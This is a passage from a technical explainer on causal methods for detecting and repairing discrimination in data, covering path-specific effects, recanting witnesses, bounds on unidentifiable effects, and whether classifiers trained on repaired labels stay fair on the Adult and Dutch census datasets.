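Zhang and colleagues presented the companion method at the KDD conference in 2017. It deals with cancellation along the direct path by requiring the difference between men's and women's rates to be smaller than τ, in either direction, within every subgroup.

The division into subgroups must block every route between sex and the decision except the direct arrow, and it must not use any consequence of the decision. In another of the paper's examples, as at Berkeley, the gap in admission rates arises only because more women apply to the subject that is harder to get into. Comparing applicants with low scores without separating them by subject gives misleading admission rates of 25% for women and 35% for men.

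Several divisions can meet this condition, but it is enough to check the one that groups people by all the direct causes of the decision other than sex. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap in any valid subgroup is a weighted average of the gaps in these groups, so if each of those gaps is below τ, the gap in every valid subgroup is too.

Adult fails this test by a wide margin. The direct causes of income form 512 combinations, of which 376 occur in the data. The gap between men and women ranges from −0.85 to 0.67 across subgroups. It exceeds 0.05 in men's favour in 90 subgroups and in women's favour in 49, but averages only 0.004 over the population.

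Many of these gaps may be due to chance, because a subgroup with only a few people can easily show a large difference. The paper therefore offers a looser criterion, which requires only a minimum proportion of the gaps to be below τ. It estimates that proportion with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a lower bound from the mean and standard deviation alone. For Adult, the bound guarantees that at least 26% of the gaps are smaller than 0.15. This is very cautious, since 237 of the 376 subgroups (63%) have a gap of 0.05 or less.

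The KDD method offers two ways to repair the labels. One solves a quadratic program with the same squared distance as PSE-DR and a separate limit for each subgroup. The other flips labels at random among the disadvantaged group's members in each subgroup until the gap falls to τ. With 1,000 applicants in the loan example, the second approach would turn refusals into approvals for 5% of the black applicants in each row, rounded up, or 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 = 26 people. The white advantage would be about 0.05 in every row, so the direct effect would be the same whichever group's postcodes and incomes were used. The approval gap would fall to about 0.23.

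The KDD method would change about as many labels as PSE-DR but reduce the gap far more. However, it would leave the effect through postcode at 0.10 because it deals only with direct discrimination.

On Adult, the quadratic program modified 676 records and random flipping modified 790, out of the 65,123 that the companion paper counts. Local massaging modified 31,506 and still left 97 subgroups with a gap above the threshold. Flipping fewer than 800 labels corrected 139 subgroups, an average of fewer than six labels each. Most of the subgroups with excessive gaps must therefore have been small or only slightly over the limit, which supports the suspicion that chance produced many of them. The repair corrects those gaps too, because it cannot distinguish them from real discrimination.

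*Anti-discrimination learning* (Zhang and Wu, 2017) distinguishes discrimination at the level of the whole system, of groups and of individuals. PSE-DR works at the system level and the KDD method at the group level. The KDD method is stricter, but it can still miss discrimination against individuals. For example, if one loan officer favours white applicants and another favours black applicants, their biases can cancel out among applicants with the same recorded attributes. The method would then find no gap in that subgroup unless the records also showed which officer made each decision.

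## Education and income: when the data cannot reveal an effect

The repair of the Adult census records treated marital status as the redlining attribute. A user might object to education instead, perhaps because universities once discriminated against women. In the causal graph that Zhang and colleagues inferred from these records, sex influences marital status, which influences income both through education and by other routes. The route through education would then be impermissible and the others permissible. Because both kinds of route run through marital status, the records do not determine the effect of the impermissible one, however many people they cover.

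### Two marital statuses in one person

The path-specific effect through education is the change in women's chance of a high income if their sex changed only along that path. A woman's education would then respond to the marital status she would have had as a man, while her income would still respond directly to the marital status she has as a woman. The calculation therefore needs both statuses for the same person, but the records contain only one.

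Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because its value along one path contradicts its value along another. A variable W is a recanting witness if

- a chosen path begins with a route from the sensitive attribute to W,
- a chosen path ends with a route from W to the decision, and
- another route from W to the decision belongs to no chosen path.

In the graph, a single line leads from the sensitive attribute to W, and two routes lead from W to the decision. Avin and colleagues prove that if the unrecorded causes of different variables are independent, the effect is identifiable exactly when the graph has no recanting witness.

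Their example of the AIDS drug AZT includes both cases. The doctor can answer the question about painkillers from the data, because headaches, a side effect of the drug, affect survival only through painkillers. The same question about antibiotics can't be answered this way, because pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness.

### A small example with invented numbers

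Let S be sex, W marriage, R higher education and Y a high income, with arrows S → W, W → R, R → Y and W → Y. Suppose 30% of women (s−) and 70% of men (s+) are married, and 80% of married people and 20% of unmarried people have higher education. The chance of a high income is as follows.

| | Higher education | No higher education |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unmarried | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A married person's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and an unmarried person's is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22. This gives 0.37 for women and 0.57 for men, a total effect of 0.20.

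For the effect through education, let x be the share of women who are married but would have been unmarried as men. The two marriage rates then determine the shares of the other three types.

| As a woman | As a man | Share of women | Change in chance of a high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | Married | 0.3 − x | 0 |
| Married | Unmarried | x | −0.24 |
| Unmarried | Married | 0.4 + x | +0.06 |
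| Unmarried | Unmarried | 0.3 − x | 0 |

Women of the second type would have higher education with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. They are still married as far as the direct arrow is concerned, so education is worth 40 points to them and they lose 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Women of the third type become more likely to have higher education, but as unmarried people they gain only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The effect is

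0.06 × (0.4 + x) − 0.24 × x = 0.024 − 0.18x.

The share x can be anything from 0 to 0.3, so the effect can be anything from −0.030 to 0.024. Because every value of x produces the same records, more data would not narrow the range.

An extra assumption can determine the effect. Under monotonicity, which here means that no married woman would have been unmarried as a man, x is zero and the effect is 0.024. If the marital status a person would have as a woman were instead independent of the one they would have as a man, x would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the effect would be 0.008. The graph does not imply either assumption.

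The problem also disappears if education is worth the same to everybody. If the bonus were 20 points regardless of marriage, the second type would lose 0.12 and the third would gain 0.12, so x would cancel and the effect would be 0.048. Avin and colleagues note that linear models in general do not have this problem. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a weaker condition for a witness measured on a continuous scale, such as years of work experience. It is enough that changing the sensitive attribute would leave people in the same order.

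With a threshold τ of 0.05, women pass the test for any possible x. For men, the effect along the same path is a loss. If their education responded to the marital status they would have had as women, their chance of a high income would fall by 9.6 to 15 percentage points. The algorithms of Zhang and colleagues limit only gains, so they ignore such losses. A test that limited the effect in both directions would find a violation, even though the exact size of the effect is unknown.

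### Why experiments do not help

Randomised experiments could show how often people marry under each value of S, but nobody can observe the same person under both. Avin and colleagues use this limit in their proof, constructing two populations that no experiment could distinguish. Each population contains three equally common types of people, and the witness is either 0 or 1.

| Type | Population 1: witness under s−, s+ | Population 2: witness under s−, s+ |
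|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both populations, the witness is 1 for two thirds of people under s− and for one third under s+. But changing S from s− to s+ changes everyone's value in population 1 and only a third of people's values in population 2. The proof then adds a copy of the witness and an outcome. The outcome is favourable if the witness or its copy is 1, and half the time otherwise. Changing S from s− to s+ only along the path through the copy raises the chance of a favourable outcome by one sixth in population 1 and has no effect in population 2.

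### Bounds on the effect

When an effect is not identifiable, a user can still ask how large it could be. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper and a lower bound. In the example, write w− for a woman's marital status and w+ for the one she would have had as a man. The effect is

Σ P(w−, w+) · P(r | w+) · P(y+ | w−, r) − P(y+ | s−),

where the sum runs over w−, w+ and r. The records reveal everything here except the joint probability P(w−, w+). They do reveal its sum over w+, which is simply P(w− | s−), the marriage rate among women.

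For the upper bound, Zhang and colleagues replace P(y+ | w−, r) in each term with its largest value over r. The variables r and w+ then occur only in the first two factors, which add up to P(w− | s−). This leaves

Σ P(w− | s−) · max P(y+ | w−, r) − P(y+ | s−),

or 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.37 = 0.08. Using the smallest value instead gives the lower bound, 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.37 = −0.11. In a larger graph, one takes the maximum or minimum only over the attributes that lie on a chosen path through a witness, together with the witness's own second value. The other attributes keep their usual probabilities.

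These bounds are correct but loose. The upper bound corresponds to every woman having higher education, and the lower bound to none having it. Changing sex could not produce either outcome, because 20% of married people lack higher education and 20% of unmarried people have it. Accounting for these education rates narrows the range to between −0.072 and 0.042. Also accounting for the marriage rate among men gives the exact range, from −0.030 to 0.024.

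The revised discovery algorithm, PSE-DD\*, reports no indirect discrimination if the upper bounds for both directions are at most τ. It reports discrimination if a lower bound exceeds τ, and otherwise returns "unknown". It would return "unknown" for the example because an upper bound, 0.08, exceeds the τ of 0.05, although the exact range rules out an effect of that size on women.

### The bounds for Adult

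Six attributes lie on causal paths from sex to income in the Adult graph, and five of them create a kite when the user names them as the redlining attribute. Only marital status does not. Zhang and colleagues report these bounds for the other five:

| Redlining attribute | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.114 | 0.361 | Unknown |
| Weekly hours | −0.027 | 0.072 | Unknown |
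| Occupation | −0.069 | 0.039 | No discrimination |
| Type of employer | −0.014 | 0.016 | No discrimination |
| Relationship | −0.086 | 0.015 | No discrimination |

The range for education is almost 48 points wide and includes both an effect seven times the threshold and an effect in the opposite direction. The verdicts for occupation and relationship depend on ignoring negative effects. If the limit applied in both directions, only the type of employer would certainly pass.

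The problem with education also depends on the graph's arrow from marital status to education, which is open to doubt because many people finish their education before they marry. If education influenced marital status instead, and sex influenced each of them separately, marital status would not be a recanting witness and the effect would be identifiable.

The printed algorithm could not have produced this table, because the sorting flaw described in the loan example prevents it from detecting a kite when there is only one redlining attribute. Zhang and colleagues make the same mistake in the text of the 2016 preprint, where they write that a child of the sensitive attribute belongs in set B, the set for permissible paths, if and only if no path leads from it through a redlining attribute to the decision. In the small example, the algorithm would put marriage only in set A, the set for impermissible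 paths, and apply the ordinary formula, which gives 0.20. This is the total effect, which includes the permissible arrow from marriage to income and is more than eight times the largest possible effect through education.

Under the article's own definition of the sets, marriage belongs in both, and the algorithm would go on to compute bounds.

Nabi and Shpitser also suggest adding paths to the impermissible set until the effect becomes identifiable. Here that would mean treating every route through marriage as impermissible. The result would again be 0.20, but it would now be the correct value for a broader effect. This choice is reasonable only for a user who also objects to the influence of marriage.

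### Two ways to repair the labels

Zhang and colleagues offer two repairs for a graph with a kite. The original algorithm, PSE-DR, first deletes arrows into the decision until no impermissible route through the witness remains. The ordinary repair then finds the closest table for the decision that does without those arrows. The revised algorithm, PSE-DR\*, keeps all the arrows and requires the upper bound of the indirect effect to be at most τ. For Adult with education as the redlining attribute, the results were:

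| | PSE-DR | PSE-DR\* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Upper bound of indirect effect | 0 | 0.050 |
| Distortion, χ² (ten thousands) | 1.499 | 1.106 |

Deleting arrows removes the whole effect, since every path through education is part of the kite. PSE-DR\* leaves as much of the effect as the threshold allows and distorts the data about a quarter less than deleting arrows does. Its distortion is close to the 1.038 from the ordinary repair for marital status at the same threshold.

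Deletion can also remove justified influences. If education influences occupation, the algorithm deletes the arrow from occupation to income. The new labels then leave out occupation's effect on income, including the effect of differences between occupations that have nothing to do with education. The printed deletion routine also needs a correction, because it deletes arrows that come from descendants of the redlining attribute, and the article's notation does not count an attribute as its own descendant. Taken literally, the routine would keep a direct arrow from education to income.

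Zhang and colleagues prove that PSE-DR\* never does worse than PSE-DR on the squared distance that both minimise. Once the arrows are gone, the decision no longer depends on any attribute over which the upper bound takes a maximum, so the bound equals the effect itself. Any table available to PSE-DR therefore also satisfies the limits of PSE-DR\*, which allow other tables as well.

When a bound is loose, PSE-DR\* can change labels unnecessarily. In the small example, it would change labels to lower the upper bound from 0.08 to 0.05, although the effect on women cannot exceed 0.024. Tighter bounds would therefore mean fewer changes to the records.

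### The tightest possible bounds

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to compute the exact range. It describes each person by how a variable would respond to every combination of its parents' values. If the variable and its single parent have two values each, there are four possible response patterns, which for marriage are the four rows of the table with x. The share of people with each pattern is unknown, but the shares must add up to one and reproduce the recorded data. The effect is a weighted sum of the shares, so a linear program can find its smallest and largest possible values. Because the program covers every population that fits the data, no method could give tighter bounds without further assumptions.

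In a simulation with four two-valued variables, the true effect was 0.1793. The older bounds ran from −0.2605 to 0.2656, which left open whether there was any discrimination. The new bounds ran from 0.1772 to 0.1836, well above that paper's threshold of 0.1.

The number of response types grows very fast with the number of parents. A two-valued variable has 256 response types if it has three two-valued parents and 65,536 if it has four. Wu and colleagues point out that a kite requires response types only for the witness, which keeps many problems manageable. They leave building these bounds into a fair classifier to future work.

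Their definition of fairness, path-specific counterfactual fairness, also lets the user fix facts about a person before changing the sensitive attribute. If the user fixes no facts and chooses the impermissible paths, it is the measure of Zhang and colleagues with a limit in both directions. If the user fixes all of a person's attributes and chooses every path, it becomes counterfactual fairness. The range can then be very wide. When the simulation included a hidden common cause, each of the four intervals for people with particular attributes was 100 points wide.

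*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the share of people whom a change harms along a given path. In the small example, changing sex along the path through education would lower the chances of between 0% and 30% of the women, while the average changes by at most three points.

Yan and colleagues analysed Moving to Opportunity, a randomised American experiment that offered low-income families housing vouchers. The vouchers improved adults' mental health on average, but the researchers estimate that they made at least 27% of participants worse off through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. Their method assumes that the distribution of outcomes along each path is identifiable and bounds only how the outcomes combine within a person, so it does not solve the recanting witness problem. If the vouchers also changed people's jobs,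 and jobs affected both mental health and where people later lived, employment would be a recanting witness and the 27% estimate would no longer be justified.

### Independence between worlds

Even a graph without a kite needs an assumption that no experiment on the same variables can test. In the loan example, the formula for the direct effect assumes that two facts about a black applicant are independent across applicants. The first is whether the bank would approve the applicant as white, given a particular postcode and income. The second is the applicant's actual postcode and income. Researchers call this cross-world independence, because the first fact belongs to a world in which the applicant is white and the second to a world in which the applicant is black. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that observed data carry no information about how the two depend on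 each other.

Two schools of causal inference disagree about whether to assume cross-world independence. In Pearl's model, each variable has its own unrecorded causes, which are independent of those of other variables and the same in every world. Cross-world independence then follows whenever there is no recanting witness. Zhang and colleagues rely on this model. James Robins developed a more cautious model that makes assumptions only about what happens within a single world. In Robins's model, the graph and the data do not determine the path-specific effects even when there is no recanting witness.

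Andrews and Didelez illustrate the disagreement with knee replacements. Suppose researchers want to know how much of the operation's effect on quality of life comes from faster walking. An unrecorded gene slows walking only in people who keep their natural knee, and lowers quality of life only in people who have surgery, by causing bad scars. Because the gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life in the same group, it does not distort comparisons within either group. But it connects a patient's walking speed without surgery to the same patient's quality of life with surgery, and the standard formula relies on the assumption that no such connection exists.

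Without the assumption, the range of possible effects can be wide. Andrews and Didelez give bounds that Robins and Thomas Richardson derived for two-valued variables. The same reasoning applies to the four combinations of postcode and income in the original loan example. If the bank treated black applicants as white, their approval rate could be anything from 0 to 0.78, so the direct effect, which is 0.10 under the assumption, could be between −0.32 and 0.46.

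Plausible violations may cause much smaller errors. Andrews and Didelez tried 327,680 combinations of settings for the knee example. When the outcome was a yes-or-no version of quality of life, the standard formula was wrong by at most four percentage points. This error is small compared with the bounds but nearly as large as the usual threshold of five points, so an effect close to τ deserves caution.

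Researchers can avoid this dispute in practice when they measure the direct effect. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) divides the cause into components that an experimenter could change separately. One component would be race as the bank perceives it, and another would be race as it shapes an applicant's life. Experiments that change only the name on an application then measure the direct effect in a single world. The paper proves that this approach and Pearl's agree except where there is a recanting witness. Dividing sex into components could not help in the education example, because the permissible and impermissible paths both start with the same arrow from sex.

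### Interventional effects

Many statisticians instead measure an interventional effect, which is the difference between giving each woman an education drawn at random from the distribution among men and giving her one drawn at random from the distribution among women. They don't need to know what education each woman would have had as a man, and they can identify the effect from the records even when there is a kite.

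In the small example, 62% of men and 38% of women have higher education. Drawing a woman's education at random from the men's distribution therefore raises her chance of higher education by 24 points. The effect of higher education on income is 40 points for the 30% of women who are married and 10 points for the rest, or 19 points on average. The interventional effect is 0.24 × 0.19 = 0.046, almost twice the largest possible path-specific effect.

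The two numbers differ because the lottery breaks the link between education and marriage. It gives higher education to more of the married women, who benefit most from it, whereas a change of sex along the path could never raise a married woman's chance of higher education. An interventional effect is therefore a sensible measure for a policy that would allocate education by lottery, but it can mislead a user who wants to know what the path contributed to past decisions. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) collects passages in which researchers substitute interventional effects for effects they cannot identify.

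Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes that any measure of an indirect effect must be zero if the path affects nobody. Interventional effects fail this test. Suppose that in the example education does not affect unmarried people's incomes, and that no married woman would have been unmarried as a man. Married women would keep their education, and unmarried women's education would not affect their incomes, so the path would affect no one. The interventional effect would still be 0.24 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.029.

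Miles also shows that most of the extra assumptions under which interventional effects pass the test would identify the ordinary indirect effect too, which removes the main reason for using interventional effects instead. A developer could easily put an interventional effect into the repair program, since it is a weighted sum of the decision's probabilities. But the repair might then change people's labels because of a path that never affected any of them.

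## Dutch census occupations: whether predictions follow the repaired labels

Label repair helps future applicants only if a classifier trained on the repaired labels reproduces them. As before, let s be the sensitive attribute and q the values of the decision's other causes. The method assumes that

P(ŷ+ | s, q) = P′(y+ | s, q) for every combination of s and q.

The left side is the rate at which the classifier approves people with those attributes, and P′ is the repaired probability table. If the two sides match, every path-specific effect is the same in the predictions as in the repaired labels, because the classifier replaces only the decision's probability table in the formulas. Matching only the two groups' overall approval rates preserves the total effect but not the effects along separate paths.

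In the 2016 preprint, Zhang and colleagues claimed that classifiers trained on repaired data would not discriminate. They tested the claim with two kinds of classifier, only on the Adult census records, and it held. The same researchers then proved in *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (IJCAI 2018) that predictions can discriminate even if the training labels do not. Their journal article includes a dataset on which the repair failed in this way.

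### The Dutch census test

The 2001 Dutch census dataset has 60,421 records with 12 attributes. The sensitive attribute is sex, the label is whether a person has a high-level occupation, and the redlining attribute is marital status. Zhang and colleagues found a direct effect of 0.220 and an effect through marital status of only 0.001, whereas in Adult most of the effect was through marital status. Their repair algorithm, PSE-DR, reduced the direct effect to 0.049, just below the threshold τ of 0.05. The two older local methods overcorrected, as they had on Adult, leaving direct effects of −0.081 and −0.100.

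The researchers then repaired only the training part of each dataset, trained four kinds of classifier on it, and measured the effects in the predictions for the remaining records. The classifiers included a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that best separates the two labels.

| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | SVM |
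|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census: direct effect | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| Accuracy, trained on original labels | 83.45% | 82.46% | 83.12% | 83.70% |
| Accuracy, trained on repaired labels | 81.93% | 81.36% | 81.57% | 82.10% |
| Adult: direct effect | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Adult: effect through marital status | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy, trained on original labels | 81.70% | 81.77% | 81.81% | 81.78% |
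| Accuracy, trained on repaired labels | 81.30% | 80.55% | 80.56% | 80.54% |

All four classifiers exceeded the limit on the Dutch data, and three of them had about twice the direct effect of their training labels. The repair still helped, since the largest of these effects was less than half of the original 0.220. On Adult, the direct effect also grew, from 0.013 in the repaired labels to between 0.022 and 0.045 in the predictions, but every effect stayed within the limit because the labels started far enough below it.

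Accuracy falls by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. For Adult this loss is less trivial than it sounds, because only about a quarter of the people in it have a high income (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018, *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*), so predicting a low income for everybody would already be right about 75% of the time. However, the test records kept their original labels, so accuracy partly measures agreement with discriminatory decisions, and a classifier that stopped discriminating would have to disagree with some of them.

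### How rounding enlarges a small difference

Most classifiers estimate a probability and then output the more likely label. Suppose the repaired chance of approval is 0.52 for white applicants and 0.48 for black applicants, and the data have no other attributes. The difference of 0.04 passes the test. But a classifier that learns both probabilities exactly will approve every white applicant and no black applicant, so the effect in its predictions is 1. This rule is the most accurate one available, and it is right for 52% of each group.

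A classifier could instead sample its output, approving each white applicant with probability 0.52 and each black applicant with probability 0.48. The expected difference stays at 0.04, and accuracy falls slightly, to 0.52² + 0.48² = 50.1%. Accuracy falls more where the labels are more predictable. If 90% of similar applicants were approved, always outputting the more likely label would be right 90% of the time, and sampling only 82%. Sampling also means that two applicants with identical records can get different answers by chance, which a bank would find hard to explain to the applicant it refused.

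If a classifier outputs the likelier label instead of sampling one, race changes a prediction only when it moves someone's estimated chance across 50%. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many people are close to 50%, which the repair does not control. In the loan example, one repair halved the bonuses for being white and for having a good postcode. High-income applicants then had approval chances between 58% and 73%, and the others between 18% and 33%. The classifier would approve all the high-income applicants and no others, so both impermissible effects would disappear.

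If the bank had been stricter and every chance were ten points lower, applicants with a high income and a bad postcode would have a chance of 0.53 if white and 0.48 if black. The classifier would then treat them differently.

| | Labels, original bank | Predictions, original bank | Labels, stricter bank | Predictions, stricter bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White approval rate | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
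| Black approval rate | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Direct effect | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Effect through postcode | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Effect through income | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Both banks' labels meet the threshold exactly, but in the stricter bank's predictions the effect through postcode is four times the threshold and the direct effect is more than five times. Withholding race from that classifier would remove the direct effect but leave the effect through postcode at 0.20. Applicants with a high income and a bad postcode would then all have the same average chance, 0.495, so the classifier would refuse them all, whatever their race.

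A developer might allow for this by repairing the labels to a stricter threshold. On the Dutch data, setting τ to 0.025 reduced the direct effect in the labels to 0.022, while the χ² measure of distortion rose only from 1.104 to 1.279 (in ten thousands). If a classifier doubled that effect, its predictions would still meet the original threshold. But the effect could more than double, because probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 still lead to opposite predictions.

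### The classifier as a new mechanism

*Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* treats using a classifier as a change to the causal model: the classifier's rule replaces the mechanism by which the bank decides, while the mechanisms that produce race, postcode and income stay the same. Discrimination in prediction is the effect of the sensitive attribute in this new model. The repair constrained the mechanism behind the training labels, but it did not constrain the classifier's rule.

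The paper counts the whole total effect as discriminatory and assumes that the sensitive attribute has no causes in the graph. Discrimination is then the gap in approval rates, and for the training records

gap in predictions = gap in labels + error bias,

error bias = (FP+ − FN+) − (FP− − FN−).

FP+ is the share of the advantaged group that the classifier approves despite a refusal label (false positives), and FN+ is the share it refuses despite an approval label (false negatives). FP− and FN− are the same shares for the disadvantaged group. The equation holds because each false positive adds an approval and each false negative removes one, so a group's predicted approval rate is its approval rate in the labels plus FP − FN.

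For the stricter bank, the classifier has 23.4% false positives and 8.4% false negatives among white applicants, which raises their approval rate by 15 points. Among black applicants it has 5.0% false positives and 20.0% false negatives, which lowers their approval rate by 15 points. The error bias of 0.30 plus the 0.18 gap in the labels gives the 0.48 gap in the predictions.

The error bias cannot exceed the sum of the two groups' error rates. A classifier that misclassifies 2% of each group can shift the gap by at most four points, but one that misclassifies 18% could shift it by 36. Neither fair labels nor balanced errors are enough to ensure fair predictions, because the gap depends on the sum of the label bias and the error bias. The two can also cancel, so a classifier with unbalanced errors trained on discriminatory labels can produce no gap.

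### How many records the guarantee needs

The equation describes the training records, and the gap among new applicants will differ from it by chance. The paper's main theorem limits this difference. With a probability of at least 1 − δ(t),

|gap in predictions for the population| ≤ |gap in training labels + error bias| + t.

If the learning algorithm chooses from a finite set of |H| possible classifiers,

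δ(t) = 4 |H|² exp(−t² · n+ n− / n),

where n+ and n− are the numbers of training records from the two groups and n is their sum. The number of possible classifiers matters because the algorithm uses the same records to choose among them. The more there are to choose from, the greater the risk that the chosen one has a smaller gap on these records than in the population. For infinite sets, a similar formula uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are.

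With 1,000 possible classifiers and groups of equal size, about 29,000 records are enough to keep the chance error below five points with 95% probability. A classifier that can assign any label to each of the 1,024 combinations of ten binary attributes would need about 2.3 million in the worst case. In the paper's simulations with 10,000 records, a decision tree's gap was 0.138 both on the training records and in the population.

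The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. A dataset of 100,000 records with 1,000 black applicants gives roughly the same guarantee as 4,000 records split evenly between the two groups.

### Why the repair may change only labels

The theorem carries over from repaired data to real applicants only if attributes have the same distribution in both. Changing only the labels preserves that distribution, so once the classifier replaces the decision, the same model describes the repaired data and the real population. If the repair also changes attributes, the two models differ, because new applicants' attributes have not been repaired.

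The invented test scores used earlier to explain disparate-impact removal show how much this can matter. The repair moved the average score from 550 for women and 400 for men to 475 for both. If the scores follow bell curves and a classifier learns to accept everyone above 475, it accepts half of each group in the repaired data. Applied to the unrepaired scores, the same rule accepts 77% of the women and 7% of the men.

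Zhang and colleagues had observed this in the preprint. On Adult, disparate-impact removal reduced the indirect effect to 0.050 in the training data, but the effect was 0.167 in the predictions of an SVM and 0.168 in those of a decision tree. Altering new applicants' attributes in the same way would restore the match but require knowing each applicant's group. The 2018 paper also lists preferential sampling among the methods without a guarantee. That method changes nobody's attributes, but it duplicates and drops records, which changes how common each combination is.

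PSE-DR meets the condition only if its causal graph is correct. It changes a single probability table but then generates new records from the graph. If the graph omits a real causal link between postcode and income, the generated applicants will have a different mix of attributes from real ones.

### The two-phase remedy

The paper's remedy has two phases, because changing the training data also changes the classifier's errors. The developer first modifies the labels until their gap is within τ, then trains a classifier and checks whether the gap plus the error bias is also within τ. If not, the second phase adjusts the classifier's output.

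The paper makes this adjustment with RandomFlip, a procedure that reverses some predictions at random, with a separate probability for each group. If a group has more false positives than false negatives, changing some of its approvals to refusals balances the two. For the stricter bank, changing a quarter of white approvals to refusals would lower the white approval rate from 60% to 45%, the rate in the labels. Changing 17% of black refusals to approvals would raise the black approval rate from 12% to 27%.

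To test the remedy, the researchers learned a causal model from Adult and treated it as the true population, in which the gap between men and women was 0.13. They drew 100 training sets of each size and removed the gap from the labels by massaging. For comparison, they applied disparate-impact removal to the same data and then adjusted that classifier's errors too. The table shows the average gaps for decision tree classifiers.

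| Training records | Massaged labels | Predictions without flipping | Predictions with flipping | Predictions after changing attributes, with flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.107 |

Repairing the labels removed only about half of the gap from the predictions. Training on twenty times as many records hardly changed this, so small samples are not the main cause of the remaining gap. The gap varied widely between training sets, with a standard deviation of almost six points even at 10,000 records, so a developer who trains only one classifier could see no problem or a large one. Flipping brought the average gap well below 0.05 and reduced the standard deviation to about two points. Changing the attributes left a gap of around ten points even after flipping.

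The experiment did not measure how much the flipping reduced accuracy. RandomFlip also requires each new applicant's group and treats applicants with the same prediction differently based on group. In the United States, that would be harder to defend than changing labels in a training set.

### Effects along separate paths

The theorem and the remedy cover only total effects, and the paper leaves other measures of discrimination to future work. Matching the total effect can leave a path-specific effect far too large. After the flipping described above, the stricter bank's gap is 0.18, the same as in the repaired labels, and the direct effect is 0.03. But the effect through postcode is still 0.17, more than three times the threshold, because random flipping raises the approval rate of refused black applicants but does little to reduce the classifier's dependence on their postcodes.

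The equation for error bias does have a counterpart for single paths. Let e(s, q) be the classifier's approval rate minus the repaired approval probability for people with attributes s and q. Then

direct effect in predictions = direct effect in labels + Σ P(q | s−) · [e(s+, q) − e(s−, q)].

For the stricter bank, the added term is 0.23, which raises the effect from 0.05 to 0.28. Almost all of this increase comes from applicants with a high income and a bad postcode. To predict the effect, a developer therefore needs the errors for each combination of attributes, not just the groups' overall error rates. It is simpler to run the discovery algorithm PSE-DD on the predictions, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Dutch census.

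In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) develop a path-specific theory of rounding probabilities into predictions. They define the margin complement as the rounded prediction minus the probability before rounding. If a person's estimated chance is 0.51 and the classifier rounds it to 1, the margin complement is 0.49. Along each type of path (direct, through intermediate attributes, or through common causes), the sensitive attribute's effect on the prediction is its effect on the probability plus its effect on the margin complement. They prove that with an optimal probability estimate, the effect on the probability equals the effect on the labels. The effect on the margin complement comes entirely from rounding.

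One of the paper's hiring examples shows how rounding can double an effect. The example treats qualification as having a PhD or not, but the paper's result applies to a continuous score. Suppose this score is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.1 to 1.1 among men. The chance of being hired is 0.1, plus half the score, plus 0.05 for men. In the labels, the direct effect and the effect through qualifications are both 0.05. A classifier that rounds these chances, hiring everyone with at least 50%, requires a score of 0.8 from women and 0.7 from men. It hires 20% of the women but would hire 30% if it treated them as men, so the direct effect doubles to 0.10. The effect through qualifications also doubles.

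The method of Zhang and colleagues does not address whether predictions may enlarge an effect through a permissible path. For the original bank, the effect through income rose from 0.08 in the labels to 0.20 in the predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of business necessity. The weak version lets predictions carry over the effect in the labels but not enlarge it through rounding, while the strong version allows both. The bank's classifier would pass only under the strong version, and Plečko and Bareinboim want regulators to specify which version applies.

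They also studied intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, simulating a system that keeps the half of patients with the highest predicted risk in the most acute unit. The direct path reduced black patients' chance of acute care, and the cut-off reduced it further. The rounding effect was large for only a few patients, which is consistent with it mainly affecting people near the cut-off. But their decomposition combines all attributes influenced by race into one indirect effect, so it cannot separate an impermissible path through postcode from a permissible one through income.

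### Other causes of unequal errors

Sampling the output solves the problem only if the classifier has learned the repaired table correctly. Liu and colleagues give an example with two women and two men. One woman and one man have a favourable label, so there is no gap between the sexes. The only other attribute is a performance rating, which is high for the woman with the favourable label and low for everyone else. A classifier that cannot see sex gives a favourable prediction only to the woman with the high rating, so the gap is 0.50. Sampling would reduce the gap only to 0.33, because the classifier would give each of the three people with a low rating a one-in-three chance of a favourable prediction.

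The same researchers tested four datasets. They used an existing fairness method to produce new labels with a smaller gap between the sexes, trained five kinds of classifier on those labels, and measured the gap in the predictions.

| Dataset | Gap in new labels | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.007 | 0.092 to 0.248 |
| Canadian census | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.045 |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0 to 0.054 |
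| Recidivism | 0.097 | 0.095 to 0.109 |

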